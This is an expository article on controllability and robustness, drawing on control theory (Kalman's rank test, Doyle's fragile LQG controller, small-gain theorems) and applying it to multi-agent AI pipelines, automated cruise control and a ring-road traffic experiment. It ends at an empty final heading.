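# Controllability and robustness of AI systems made of interacting components

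## Feedback, controllability and robustness: the ideas needed

Controllability is the ability to bring a system from one condition to another by choosing its inputs. Robustness is a system's ability to keep a stated property, such as returning to a steady state, under every disturbance or modelling error within a stated bound. Both ideas belong to control theory, the branch of applied mathematics about influencing how machines and other changing systems behave. In *Mathematical Control Theory*, Sontag (1998) traces control devices from James Watt's steam-engine governor to autopilots and industrial robots, and credits the engineer Rudolf Kalman with making controllability a subject in its own right.

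Many AI systems now consist of interacting parts. For example, one language model writes prompts for another, or a small controller adjusts the internal activity of a large model. Automated cars share a road with human drivers, and developers train new models on text that older models wrote. In each case, somebody can choose a few inputs and wants to control how the whole system behaves.

Researchers have begun to apply control theory to such systems. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats a language model as a dynamical system, meaning one whose present condition and inputs determine its next condition. Most of this research concerns one model or one agent at a time. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools or messages and reading the results. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews three lines of control-theoretic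 work on agents and finds that none describes what happens when controlled agents interact. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) leaves systems of several agents to future work. The study of interacting components therefore has to draw on older results about connected machines, and most of those results assume linear systems.

"Control" here means steering a system through its inputs. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which is operational and acts before or during a system's operation, from oversight, which is a matter of governance or comes after the fact, as when an auditor reads last month's logs.

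### A planner, two workers and a checker

Suppose a company uses four agents to write software. The planner splits the operator's request into two jobs. One worker writes the database code and the other writes the web page. The checker runs the combined program and sends a list of faults to the workers, who fix them. This repeats until the program passes or the operator stops it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a system much like this, with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026), it is meant for sessions lasting several hours.

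| Term | Meaning | In the four-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the system now that, with future inputs, determines what it does next | The text that each agent currently holds, the files in the shared folder, messages still unread |
| Control input | The quantity an operator or controller may choose | The request, the standing instructions, later corrections |
| Output | What an observer can measure | The program, the test results, the logs |
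| Disturbance | An influence that nobody steering the system chooses | Randomness in the models' choice of words, a failed download, a misleading web page |
| Feedback | An arrangement in which a system's output affects its later input | The fault list that goes back to the workers; the operator who reads the program and changes the request |

The state is the least obvious entry. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes it as the least information about the past needed to predict the past's effect on the future. The finished program doesn't contain enough information to be the state, because two runs can produce the same program while, in one of them, a worker's notes contain a false assumption that will cause trouble at the next request.

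Whether a quantity is an input depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The fault list is an input to a worker, but it is internal to the system as a whole, and the operator cannot control it directly. Manheim and Homewood similarly note that a manager can describe a factory line with a human inspector as either two systems or one.

Feedback also needs specific criteria. Anthropic's evaluator could grade reliably only after its designer turned questions like whether a design is good into concrete criteria. If the criteria are poor, the loop will still run, but the workers will fix the wrong things.

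### Reaching, settling and observing

The reachable set of a state contains all the states that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from it. One can define a reachable set of outputs in the same way, which is often more practical for a language model. A system is controllable if the reachable set of every state is the whole state space. Null controllability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the operator can bring every state to one chosen state of rest, usually written as zero.

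A system that can reach a state may not be able to stay there. A thrown ball, for example, reaches the height of a shelf and keeps moving. Staying in a state depends on stability. Sontag's definition of asymptotic stability requires a system that starts near the resting state to stay near it and eventually return to it. The first requirement rules out systems that return only after moving far away.

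Engineers often accept stabilisability, a weaker property than full controllability. A system is stabilisable if the motions that no input can affect die out by themselves, since feedback can then make the others die out too. Some authors use a weaker definition, which requires only that the unaffected motions stay bounded, and the difference matters in one of the examples below.

Observability is the ability to work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Kalman showed that it is the mathematical dual of controllability. It differs from interpretability, which is the degree to which people can explain how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. An engineer might recover every number inside a neural network and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

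### Near one state, or everywhere

The words "local" and "global" are used for two different contrasts. One is between states near a given state and the whole state space, and the other is between a single component and the connected system. A system can do well in one sense and badly in the other.

For the contrast between nearby states and all states, take a single number that doubles at every step, with an operator who can add or subtract at most 1:

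x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1.

From 0.9 the operator can bring the number to zero. Choosing u = −1 three times gives 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, and u = −0.4 then gives exactly 0. From 1, the strongest possible correction, u = −1, gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the number stays at 1. From 1.1, repeating that correction gives 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8. The excess over 1 at least doubles at each step, whatever the input, because 2x + u − 1 is at least 2(x − 1). So no sequence of inputs leads from 1 or more back to 0, and by symmetry the same holds from −1 or less.

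However, a single step can move the system between any two states within one third of zero. Local controllability is the ability to steer between any states close to a given state, and global controllability is the ability to steer from any state to any other. The doubling system is locally controllable at zero but not globally controllable.

The operator may be unable to return to 0, but can reach any number from 0 given enough steps. It can get as far as 1 in one step, 3 in two and 7 in three. If the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 2, the operator can return to 0 from every state but can never reach 2 from 0.

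Both patterns are general. Sontag proves that, for linear systems in continuous time with bounded inputs, the operator can bring every state to zero only if no motion of the system grows exponentially by itself, and can reach every state from zero only if none decays exponentially by itself. Hu (2001) treats discrete time, where a controllable system with bounded inputs may likewise be able to return to zero only from a limited set of states, called the "null controllable region". For the doubling system, that region is everything strictly between −1 and 1.

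Without the limit on u, the problem disappears, because u = z − 2x takes any x to any z in one step. For linear systems with unlimited inputs, local and global controllability coincide. They can differ only when inputs are limited or the system is nonlinear, and both are true of real AI systems.

A nonlinear system can also be globally controllable without being locally controllable. Sontag describes a point that circles the origin at constant speed while the input changes only its distance from the origin. The operator can move the point between any two positions other than the origin, but moving it slightly farther out along the same ray takes a full turn around the origin. Sontag's definition of local controllability requires the path to stay close as well as the endpoints, so this system does not meet it. The requirement makes sense for an AI system in use, because a correction that causes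 a long stretch of bad output on the way is not small for the people who receive that output.

The usual way to test whether a nonlinear system is controllable near a chosen state is to test its best linear approximation there. If the approximation is controllable, the system is locally controllable. If not, the test is inconclusive. Sontag starts with a two-variable system that passes the test, then changes how the input enters. When the input enters only through its cube, the linear approximation contains no input, but the operator can still steer the system locally. When it enters only through its square, the approximation is the same, but no input can push one of the variables below zero.

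### One component, or the whole

Component-level controllability means that the operator can steer a part when it stands alone. System-level controllability means that the operator can steer the connected whole with the inputs that are actually available. Two identical components with one shared input are enough to pull these apart:

x1(t+1) = a x1(t) + u(t)
x2(t+1) = a x2(t) + u(t)

This time the input u has no limit. Either component alone can reach any target in one step. But subtracting one equation from the other cancels u, so the difference x1 − x2 is multiplied by a at each step, whatever the operator does. If the two numbers start equal, they stay equal, and no input can bring them to 1 and 0.

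In this small case the subtraction is easy to spot. Kalman's rank test finds such obstacles in general. Write a linear system with n state variables as x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), where the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and B describes how the inputs enter. Start from zero and apply two inputs. The state is then AB u(0) + B u(1), a combination of the columns of B and AB. After n steps the available directions are the columns of

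B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B,

and further steps add no new ones. The system is controllable exactly when these columns together span the whole n-dimensional space, which is to say when the matrix that collects them has rank n. The same test works in continuous time.

For the two identical components, B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (a, a). AB is a multiple of B, so the matrix has rank 1, but controllability requires rank 2. If the components instead have different coefficients, a1 and a2, the rows of the matrix become (1, a1) and (1, a2). Its determinant, a2 − a1, is then nonzero, so the rank is 2. Kalman's rank condition extends this result to any number of such components on one shared input: the whole system is controllable as long as the input reaches every component and no two coefficients are equal.

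Whether the unsteerable difference shrinks, persists or grows depends on a. If a is 0.5, the difference halves at every step and soon becomes negligible, so the pair is stabilisable. If a is 1, the difference stays bounded but never shrinks. If a is 2, a gap of 0.01 exceeds 10 after ten steps, and the operator cannot prevent it.

The rank test is limited in practice because it shows only whether control is possible, not how much effort it takes. A pair of nearly identical components can pass the test and still be nearly uncontrollable. With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the rank is 2, so the operator can bring the pair from zero to the values 1 and 0, but doing it in two steps requires inputs of −10 and then 6. If the inputs must stay between −1 and 1, the difference between the components never exceeds 0.5, so the operator can never reach the target.

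Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, asked how the controllability of a connected system depends on that of its parts. His main results assume that the parts' characteristic roots (the rates at which their natural motions grow or decay) are all distinct. Under that assumption, two components that share an input in parallel are controllable together exactly when each is controllable alone. Without it, each component must still be controllable, but this no longer guarantees that the pair is. Gilbert's counterexample is two identical components in continuous time.

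When one component feeds the next, the whole system can be uncontrollable even if each component is controllable and the roots are distinct. In one of Gilbert's examples, the input can move each of the two states but cannot affect one fixed combination of them.

His result on feedback is perhaps the most useful for AI systems. Suppose one component is on the forward path and another is on the return path. The closed loop is controllable exactly when the open chain, the forward component followed by the return component, is controllable. Feedback can greatly improve the motions that the operator can already influence, for example by making them settle faster, but it does not change motions that the input cannot reach in the open chain.

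Later work on networks reached similar conclusions. Wang, Chen and Wang (2015), in *Controllability of networked MIMO systems*, studied networks whose nodes each have several internal variables. They found that checking the nodes and the wiring separately is not enough to establish that such a network is controllable. The network may be uncontrollable even when the wiring is controllable and every node is both controllable and observable. Xue and Roy (2018), in *Modal Barriers to Controllability in Networks with Linearly-Coupled Homogeneous Subsystems*, found that networks of identical parts have certain motions that are repeated many times, whatever the wiring. These block controllability unless a sufficient fraction of the parts receive their own inputs.

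The results above assume linear systems, and language models are far from linear, so the results apply only partly to the two workers. Suppose the workers are copies of one model and the operator can address them only through a common instruction. If they held exactly the same text and involved no randomness, they would stay identical, whether or not the system is linear. Once they differ, the analogy weakens, because a common instruction can be conditional. If only one worker's draft uses the old date format, the instruction "if your draft uses the old date format, convert it" changes that draft and leaves the other alone. No shared input to the linear pair can do this. The linear result is therefore better read as a warning about identical copies than as a proof that nobody can steer the workers separately.

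For one class of neural networks, the warning becomes a theorem. Sontag considers recurrent networks in continuous time, in which each unit changes at a rate given by the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, of a weighted sum of all the units and the inputs. Such a network is locally controllable around every state, with paths that stay close, if and only if every unit receives some input and no two units have input weights that are equal or exactly opposite. The condition does not depend on the weights between the units. When it holds, the network is also globally controllable. Two units with the same input weights therefore block local steering, much as in the linear pair. The theorem can fail for a very similar curve, the arctangent, for which Sontag gives a network of four units that meets the condition but is not controllable.

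### Gain, margins and contraction

Controllability describes what an operator could do with perfect knowledge of the system, and robustness is the degree to which the system's properties still hold when that knowledge is slightly wrong. The simplest way to study robustness is through gain, the largest factor by which a component can enlarge a signal or error that passes through it. For example, the component x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), starting from zero, has a gain of 2, because a steady input of 1 drives x towards 2 and no input between −1 and 1 can drive it further. In a loop of components, an error returns multiplied by at most the product of their gains, and by the small-gain theorem the loop is stable if that product is below 1.

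Any such guarantee rests on a model, and the model will be somewhat wrong. In the doubling system, the feedback u = −1.2x multiplies the state by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 at each step, provided the state stays close enough to zero that the limit on u does not matter. However, the loop is stable only if the true coefficient, which the model takes to be 2, is below 2.2. The stability margin is how far a component may differ from its model before the feedback loop becomes unstable. Here, the margin is 0.2 for coefficients above 2. With u = −2x, it would be 1 in either direction.

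Far from zero, where the limit on u restricts the operator, the same error has a different effect. If the coefficient is 2.2, the region from which the operator can return to zero shrinks from 1 to about 0.83. The starting point 0.9, which was safe before, goes to 0.98 and then to about 1.16. An outside push of 0.2 at every step has a similar effect and cuts the region to 0.8. A claim that a system "is robust" therefore means little without a stated property, kind of error and bound. For language models, the bound is hard to set because changing one word in a prompt can be a tiny disturbance or a large one, depending on the word.

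Some systems settle without steering. The simplest reason is that their step is a contraction, which means that each step reduces the distance between any two states to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. For example, the step that takes x to 0.5x + 3 is a contraction with c = 0.5. Starting from 0, it gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and starting from 20, it gives 13, 9.5, 7.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 6.

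To see why this always happens, let the first move have length d. The second move joins the images of the two ends of the first, so its length is at most cd. The third has length at most c²d, and so on. After k moves, all the remaining moves together cover at most cᵏd/(1 − c), which tends to zero, so the sequence closes in on a single point. This requires the state space to contain the points that its sequences close in on, as the line and the plane do. The step leaves that point fixed. No second point can stay fixed, because the step would have to both shrink the distance between the two points and leave it unchanged. Every starting state approaches the fixed point, because each step multiplies its distance from that point by at most c. This result is called Banach's fixed-point theorem.

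The factor has to be a fixed number below 1. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the step that takes x to x + 1/x also brings any two states closer together, but by a factor that approaches 1 as the numbers grow, and the states increase without limit instead of settling.

Contraction makes a system somewhat robust to disturbances. If a disturbance shifts the state by at most e at every step, the total error stays bounded because each shift shrinks at all later steps. The state ends up within about e/(1 − c) of the settling point. For shifts of 0.1, this bound is 0.2 when c = 0.5 and 10 when c = 0.99, though the system is a contraction in both cases.

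## Two optimal parts that make a fragile controller

In the 1970s, engineers had a standard way to build a controller from two components, each optimal for its own task. The first component on its own tolerates large errors in the model of the controlled system, but it was not known how much of that tolerance was guaranteed to remain once the second was added. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose full abstract is "There are none," gives a counterexample showing that the combined controller has no guaranteed minimum tolerance.

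### The regulator and the filter

LQG stands for linear quadratic Gaussian, meaning that the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the random disturbances follow the Gaussian bell curve. The first component, the regulator, sets the control input to a weighted sum of the state variables. The weights minimise a running cost that adds squared deviations of the state to squared inputs, and so penalises both large deviations and large corrections.

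The regulator needs the whole state, but sensors usually measure only part of it, so the second component, the Kalman filter, estimates the state. It runs a model of the system in parallel with the system itself, compares the predicted measurement with the actual one, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference. The correction factors minimise the mean squared error of the estimate. An LQG controller applies the regulator's weights to this estimate instead of the true state.

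When the regulator acts on the true state in continuous time, it has large stability margins for any system and cost function. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a design study for aircraft that tend to roll from side to side, gives these margins for each input. The loop stays stable at any true gain above half the assumed gain, and it tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag, a sixth of a cycle.

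These margins follow from the inequality |1 + L| ≥ 1, which holds at every frequency with the optimal regulator. The complex number L describes how a sine wave's size and timing change in one trip round the loop, leaving out the minus sign of the feedback. If L = −1 at some frequency, the wave returns unchanged and the loop is on the brink of instability. The inequality keeps L at least 1 away from −1. If the true input gain is m times the assumed one, L becomes mL, which can equal −1 only if L is a negative real number. L must then be −2 or below, so m would have to be one half or less for the loop to reach the brink of instability.

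Engineers had reasons to hope that the filter would preserve these margins. Mathematically, it solves the same problem as the regulator, with inputs and measurements exchanged. And if the model is exact, the two components do not interfere with each other, and the combined loop has only the regulator's motions and the filter's motions. Engineers call this the separation principle.

### Doyle's two-state example

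Doyle's system has two state variables, one input u and one measurement y:

dx1/dt = x1 + x2 + w
dx2/dt = x2 + m u + w
y = x1 + v

Here w is a random disturbance that pushes both variables equally, and v is measurement noise. The number m is the true gain of the input, which the designer takes to be 1. Without control, the state grows exponentially.

The cost is the long-run average of q(x1 + x2)² + u², so the weight q sets how much deviations matter compared with control effort. A second weight, σ, is the strength of w relative to v. The optimal regulator is u = −f(x1 + x2), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both of its estimates by d times the measurement error, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If both weights are 60, the square roots are 8 and both gains are 10. With z1 and z2 for the estimates, the complete controller is

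dz1/dt = z1 + z2 + 10(y − z1)
dz2/dt = z2 + u + 10(y − z1)
u = −10(z1 + z2).

To test stability, one looks for motions that grow or shrink like e^(st). The possible rates s are the roots of a polynomial of degree four, and all its coefficients must be positive if every motion is to die out. Only the last two coefficients depend on m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df = 16 + 200(m − 1)
1 + (1 − m)df = 1 + 100(1 − m)

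The first is positive only if m is above 0.92, and the second only if m is below 1.01. An input gain just over 1% higher than assumed therefore destabilises the loop. At m = 1.02, a small deviation eventually doubles about every 16 units of time. (Positive coefficients are necessary but not quite sufficient. The full test raises the lower limit to about 0.93 and leaves the upper one at 1.01.)

If the controller could measure both state variables directly, the polynomial would be s² + (10m − 2)s + 1, and the loop would be stable for every m above 0.2. Adding the filter reduces an unlimited upward margin to 1%.

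The cause is an extra feedback loop that exists only when the model is wrong. Let e1 and e2 be the differences between the true and the estimated state variables. Subtracting the filter's equations from the system's leaves a term (m − 1)u in the equation for e2. If m is exactly 1, this term vanishes and the input has no effect on the estimation error, as the separation principle requires. Otherwise the input shifts the estimate, and the regulator turns the shifted estimate into more input. For a steady input u without noise, e1 + e2 settles at 10(m − 1)u. The regulator multiplies this sum by 10, so the loop returns 100(m − 1)u as input. At m = 1.01 the loop returns exactly u, and above that it amplifies u.

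Choosing other weights does not make this example robust, because f and d are always above 4 and the upper limit of 1 + 1/(df) is therefore always below 1.0625. Raising q or σ lowers the limit further, although Doyle pointed out that control engineers had often considered these changes a way to make a design less sensitive. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses a discrete-time version with weights of 1,000 to study controllers that a program learns by trial and error. In that version, the loop is stable only for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007. A learning program that succeeds in minimising the cost function will arrive at the same fragile controller, because that controller is the optimum.

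### How general the problem is

Doyle's system was unstable, but he noted that stable systems can have equally small margins. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) give such a system in discrete time in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. They mainly study how much data is needed to learn a good LQG controller when the system's parameters are unknown. In an example modelled on Doyle's, the input gain is unknown, and a single number s sets both the cost of control and the sensor noise. As s shrinks, the sensitivity of the cost to an error in the estimated gain grows like s^(−3/2), while the corresponding quantity for the regulator or the filter alone grows like s^(−1/2). Making s a hundred times smaller therefore raises the figure tenfold for each part alone and a thousandfold for the two combined.

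The data needed for a given loss of performance grows in proportion to the sensitivity, even though the sensor has improved and the best performance achievable with a perfect model approaches a constant.

Lee and colleagues also show that the regulator's own guarantee depends on continuous time. In discrete time, the controller cannot revise a correction until the next step, so a strong correction can overshoot. In the doubling system from the previous section, for instance, the feedback u = −2x fails once the true input gain is 1.5 times the assumed one. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the optimal regulator tolerates an upward gain error of less than 2√s, which can be arbitrarily small. Postlethwaite (2000) writes in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that the margins of sampled designs approach the continuous ones as sampling gets faster.

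Still, many LQG controllers are not fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that every LQG design stays stable under some model error, but how much depends on the design. *Allowable parameter variations and robustness recovery in LQG regulators* finds that the tolerances are often small, though under some conditions they can be as large as the regulator's. In the wing-rock design, an added disturbance estimator leaves the margins at the inputs intact and only limits the gain of one sensor, to about 40 times its assumed value.

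Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design. As a remedy, he suggested designing the filter for noise that the real system does not have. In his example, this works if the fictitious noise enters where the input does, through x2 alone. As the assumed strength of this noise grows, the margins approach those of the regulator, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise.

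### The small-gain theorem

Robust control, the field that grew out of such problems, designs the loop for a whole set of possible errors at once. Its basic tool is the small-gain theorem from the previous section, which takes only a few lines to prove for two stable components. Let them have gains g1 and g2, and let outside signals r1 and r2 enter the loop in front of them. The input e1 of the first component is r1 plus the output of the second, and the input e2 of the second is r2 plus the output of the first. Write |e| for the size of a signal up to some time T, such as its largest value so far. By the definition of gain,

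|e1| ≤ |r1| + g2|e2| and |e2| ≤ |r2| + g1|e1|.

Inserting the second inequality into the first gives

(1 − g1g2)|e1| ≤ |r1| + g2|r2|.

If g1g2 is below 1, dividing by 1 − g1g2 gives a bound on e1, and the same steps give one for e2. Neither bound depends on T, so bounded outside signals cannot produce unbounded signals in the loop. The argument also works for nonlinear components as long as their gains are finite, but finding a useful bound on the gain of a language model is difficult.

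The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the earlier component x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), with its gain of 2, the theorem guarantees stability under the feedback u = kx if k is between −0.5 and 0.5. The feedback changes the coefficient to 0.5 + k, so the loop is actually stable for every k between −1.5 and 0.5. The product of the gains is 2 for both k = −1 and k = 1, but with k = −1 the state halves in size at every step while its sign alternates, and with k = 1 it grows by half at every step. The theorem does not distinguish these cases because it uses only the sizes of the gains. For a designer who knows only the size of k, however, no better guarantee is possible, because the loop already fails to settle at k = 0.5.

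The theorem also applies to Doyle's example. If we write the true input gain as m = 1 + δ, we can treat the error δ as one component, with gain |δ|, and the rest of the loop as the other. The gain of the rest of the loop is the largest factor by which it amplifies a sine wave of any frequency.

| Controller, with f = d = 10 | Gain of the rest of the loop | Range of m that the theorem guarantees | Actual stable range |
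|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with the true state | 1.25 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Above 0.2 |
| Regulator with the Kalman filter | 100 | 0.99 to 1.01 | About 0.93 to 1.01 |

For the full LQG controller, the theorem gives the exact upper limit but an overly conservative lower one. It also explains the fragility, because an input error is subject to a gain of 100 in the combined loop but only 1.25 with the regulator alone.

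### Designing for the worst error

If a large gain makes the loop fragile, the designer can choose a controller that keeps this gain small. H-infinity design does this by minimising the H-infinity norm, which is a linear system's largest amplification at any frequency. LQG design instead minimises the H2 norm, which measures the typical size of the output when noise of all frequencies enters. A loop can have a low H2 norm and still strongly amplify a narrow band of frequencies, and a model error at those frequencies can destabilise it.

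By the small-gain theorem, the inverse of a system's H-infinity norm is a lower bound on its stability radius, the size of the smallest model error that can destabilise it. *Small Gain Theorem-Based Robustness Analysis of Discrete-Time MJLSs with the Markov Chain* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends this bound to systems that switch at random between modes, which may form a continuous range. The paper applies the result to control over a network with random transmission delays.

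A single bound of this kind can be very pessimistic for a system with several components, because it doesn't account for where the errors are. Suppose two components have independent errors with gains a and b. A signal grows tenfold on the way from the second error to the first and shrinks tenfold on the way back. A full trip multiplies it by 10 × 0.1 × ab = ab, so the loop is stable as long as both gains are below 1. But the largest amplification on any path is 10, so the plain small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for gains up to 0.1. The limit is this low because the theorem also covers an error that would carry the enlarged signal straight back to the start of the tenfold path, a connection this system doesn't have.

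The structured singular value, which Doyle introduced in 1982, accounts for where the errors occur. It is the inverse of the size of the smallest error that destabilises the loop when each component's error acts only on that component. In the example it is 1, compared with 10 for the plain gain. Computing it exactly is hard when there are many errors, so engineers usually work with upper and lower bounds.

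Making a controller more robust reduces its performance. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated the size of this tradeoff for a controller that keeps mirrors aligned at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. Their pure LQG designs had the lowest possible noise but tolerated less than 10 degrees of extra phase lag, while engineers usually want at least 30. In some of these designs, the closed loop amplified signals at its worst frequency about 70 times as much as constant signals.

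Minimising this peak alone would have left no freedom to reduce noise, so MacMillan and McCuller put an upper limit on the peak and minimised noise among the controllers that met it. A limit of γ guarantees a margin of about 1/γ radians, so a limit of 1.27 gives 45 degrees, and they reached margins of about that size. Noise rose with the margin, but at the same margin as LIGO's existing hand-tuned controller, their calculated designs cut the loss of detection range about tenfold and the mirrors' total motion up to fourfold. Requiring robustness therefore sacrificed only a modest amount of performance in this case, since the existing controller was far from optimal.

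### A small-gain theorem for safety

Connecting safe components can also make them unsafe. Two robots that avoid obstacles when alone may push each other into one when they share a room. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, November 2026) presents a small-gain theorem for this kind of problem. The theorem assigns each safety requirement a number h, which is negative when the system violates the requirement. For a robot, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a chosen safe distance.

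The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, a given h can be negative only because of the starting state (whose influence fades), violations of the other requirements, outside disturbances or a fixed constant. A gain function limits how large a violation of one requirement another can cause. Second, the part of the state that can affect safety later stays bounded as long as the values of h and the disturbances do. This rules out a build-up that does not show in any value of h.

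The small-gain condition requires that a violation passing from one requirement to the next around a cycle be smaller when it returns to the first. When this holds for every cycle, the starting state, the disturbances and the constants limit the worst violation anywhere in the system. This limit can still allow h to fall below zero, so designers need a buffer, which they can add, for example, by defining h with a larger distance than the robots need.

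Some earlier theorems also imposed the condition on positive values of h, where nothing is wrong yet. Wang and colleagues impose it only on negative values, which suits controllers that do nothing until two robots come too close. Another earlier result also applied only to negative values, but it required a condition on how each h changes at every moment. The new theorem needs only a bound on its values over time. In a chain without cycles, such as a line of cars that each react only to the car ahead, there is no gain condition to check, although disturbances may still grow along the line.

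Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to a "half-spring" controller, which others had already tested on flying robots. Each robot follows a commanded velocity, and a repulsive force pushes it away like a compressed spring whenever it is too close to an obstacle or another robot. They simulated three robots among ten obstacles. For these conditions, their result requires a spring stiffness above about 8.7. All the robots kept their distance with a stiffness of 9, but came too close to the obstacles with a stiffness of 0.3.

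The cycle condition holds in both runs because the gains are about 0.89 regardless of the stiffness, so a violation that passes from one robot to another and back returns at about 0.79 of its size. The second run fails because the spring is too weak to resist the commanded motion, which raises the limit on the violation to about 4 units of distance, far more than the buffer of 0.75. A small-gain condition prevents components from amplifying each other's violations, but each component must still keep its own violations small enough.

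The result also requires the obstacles to be farther apart when there are more robots. At the simulation's spacing, it covers at most six robots, so adding a seventh would require a different proof or wider spacing.

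## Automated cars in traffic

Even in a line of cars without any feedback cycle, slight braking by one driver can grow from car to car until drivers far behind have to stop. Traffic engineers call this a phantom jam because it has no visible cause, such as an accident or a merge.

### How stable cars make an unstable line

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an empty road and keeps a set distance behind a slower car. Drivers usually choose this distance as a time, such as one second of travel.

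Suppose the car ahead slows by 1 m/s and stays at the lower speed, and the follower's response lags by two seconds. The gap shrinks by 2 metres before the follower matches the new speed. If the follower is set to stay one second behind, the gap should shrink by only 1 metre. To regain the other metre, the follower must drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, and the next car has to respond to this deeper dip in speed. Every car still ends up at the right speed and distance, so a test of one car behind a steady leader would show no fault.

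*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans et al., 2019) defines a line of cars as string stable if a disturbance to the first car has shrunk by the time it reaches the last. If each car multiplies the size of a speed dip by 1.1, the dip is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as large after twenty cars. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 of its original size. The two cases are hard to tell apart from inside one car, because a 5 mph dip becomes 5.5 mph in the first case and 4.5 mph in the second.

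Without sensor delay, the model that Gunter and colleagues use for a car with cruise control is

ds/dt = v_ahead − v
dv/dt = k1(s − η − Tv) + k2(v_ahead − v).

Here s is the gap, v is the car's speed, η is the gap at standstill and T is the chosen time gap. The constants k1 and k2 set how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. With positive constants, the car always settles behind a leader that drives steadily. For string stability, the car must also not enlarge a sine wave of any frequency in the leader's speed, and this requires

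k1T² + 2k2T ≥ 2.

Longer time gaps and stronger responses therefore make the requirement easier to meet, while sensor delay makes it harder. A car that fails the requirement amplifies slow oscillations but still damps fast ones.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from 2018, made by two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles. In the basic test, a lead car drove a fixed pattern of speeds and the test car followed with its cruise control on, while GPS receivers recorded both. They then fitted the model, including the delay, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All fourteen fitted models were string unstable. Their values of k1T² + 2k2T lie between about 0.3 and 0.9, far below the 2 required even without a delay.

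In a physical test, seven identical cars followed an automated lead car at 50 mph, each at its shortest gap setting. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one before it. The last slowed by about 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control and returned control to the driver. On average, the drop in speed grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car. A simulation of the same line with the fitted model produced a drop of only 21 mph, so the fitted models may underestimate how much the slowdown grows along the line.

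*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) also found string instability in an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, although lines of moderate size could still damp some disturbances. This fits the difference between slow and fast oscillations. Neither result shows that cruise control makes traffic worse overall, because human drivers amplify disturbances too. The seven-car study left the comparison with human drivers to later work.

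### One controlled car on a ring

If a few cars can change how disturbances travel, a designer might also use them to calm the rest of the traffic. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre single-lane ring. Earlier experiments by Sugiyama and colleagues had shown that human drivers produce stop-and-go waves on such a road even without a merge or obstacle.

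In Stern and colleagues' experiment, only one car had special speed control, and a person steered it throughout. The researchers told the other drivers to follow the car ahead without passing it and to close any gap that opened. This kept them from smoothing out the waves themselves.

In a stop-and-go wave, each car alternates between driving faster and slower than the average speed. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance without braking. The gap in front of it grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when that car slows down, and the driver behind it follows a car moving at a steady speed.

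The team tried three ways of doing this. In the first experiment, a program called FollowerStopper held a speed the team supplied, unless the car ahead was too close. In the second, a trained driver did the same using the speedometer. In the third, a program estimated the average speed from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, or about one lap. The table compares the uncontrolled period when a wave was present with the best period under control.

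| Measure | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Program with its own speed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

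The first experiment gives good evidence that the controlled car caused the change, because the team varied the car's speed during the run. At 6.5 m/s the wave weakened, and at 7.5 m/s, almost the average speed of the traffic, it nearly vanished. At 8 m/s the car repeatedly caught up with the one ahead and had to brake, and a wave formed again. The wave subsided when the team went back to 7.5 m/s and reappeared when they switched the control off.

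The evidence on throughput is weaker. In the first experiment, throughput peaked at 2,133 cars per hour after the control was turned off, so the drivers may simply have become faster during the run. In the third experiment, traffic was smoother and used less fuel before the wave, when throughput was 2,160 cars per hour, than it did later under control. That controller removed most of the wave but did not restore the earlier flow.

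### What one car can and cannot steer

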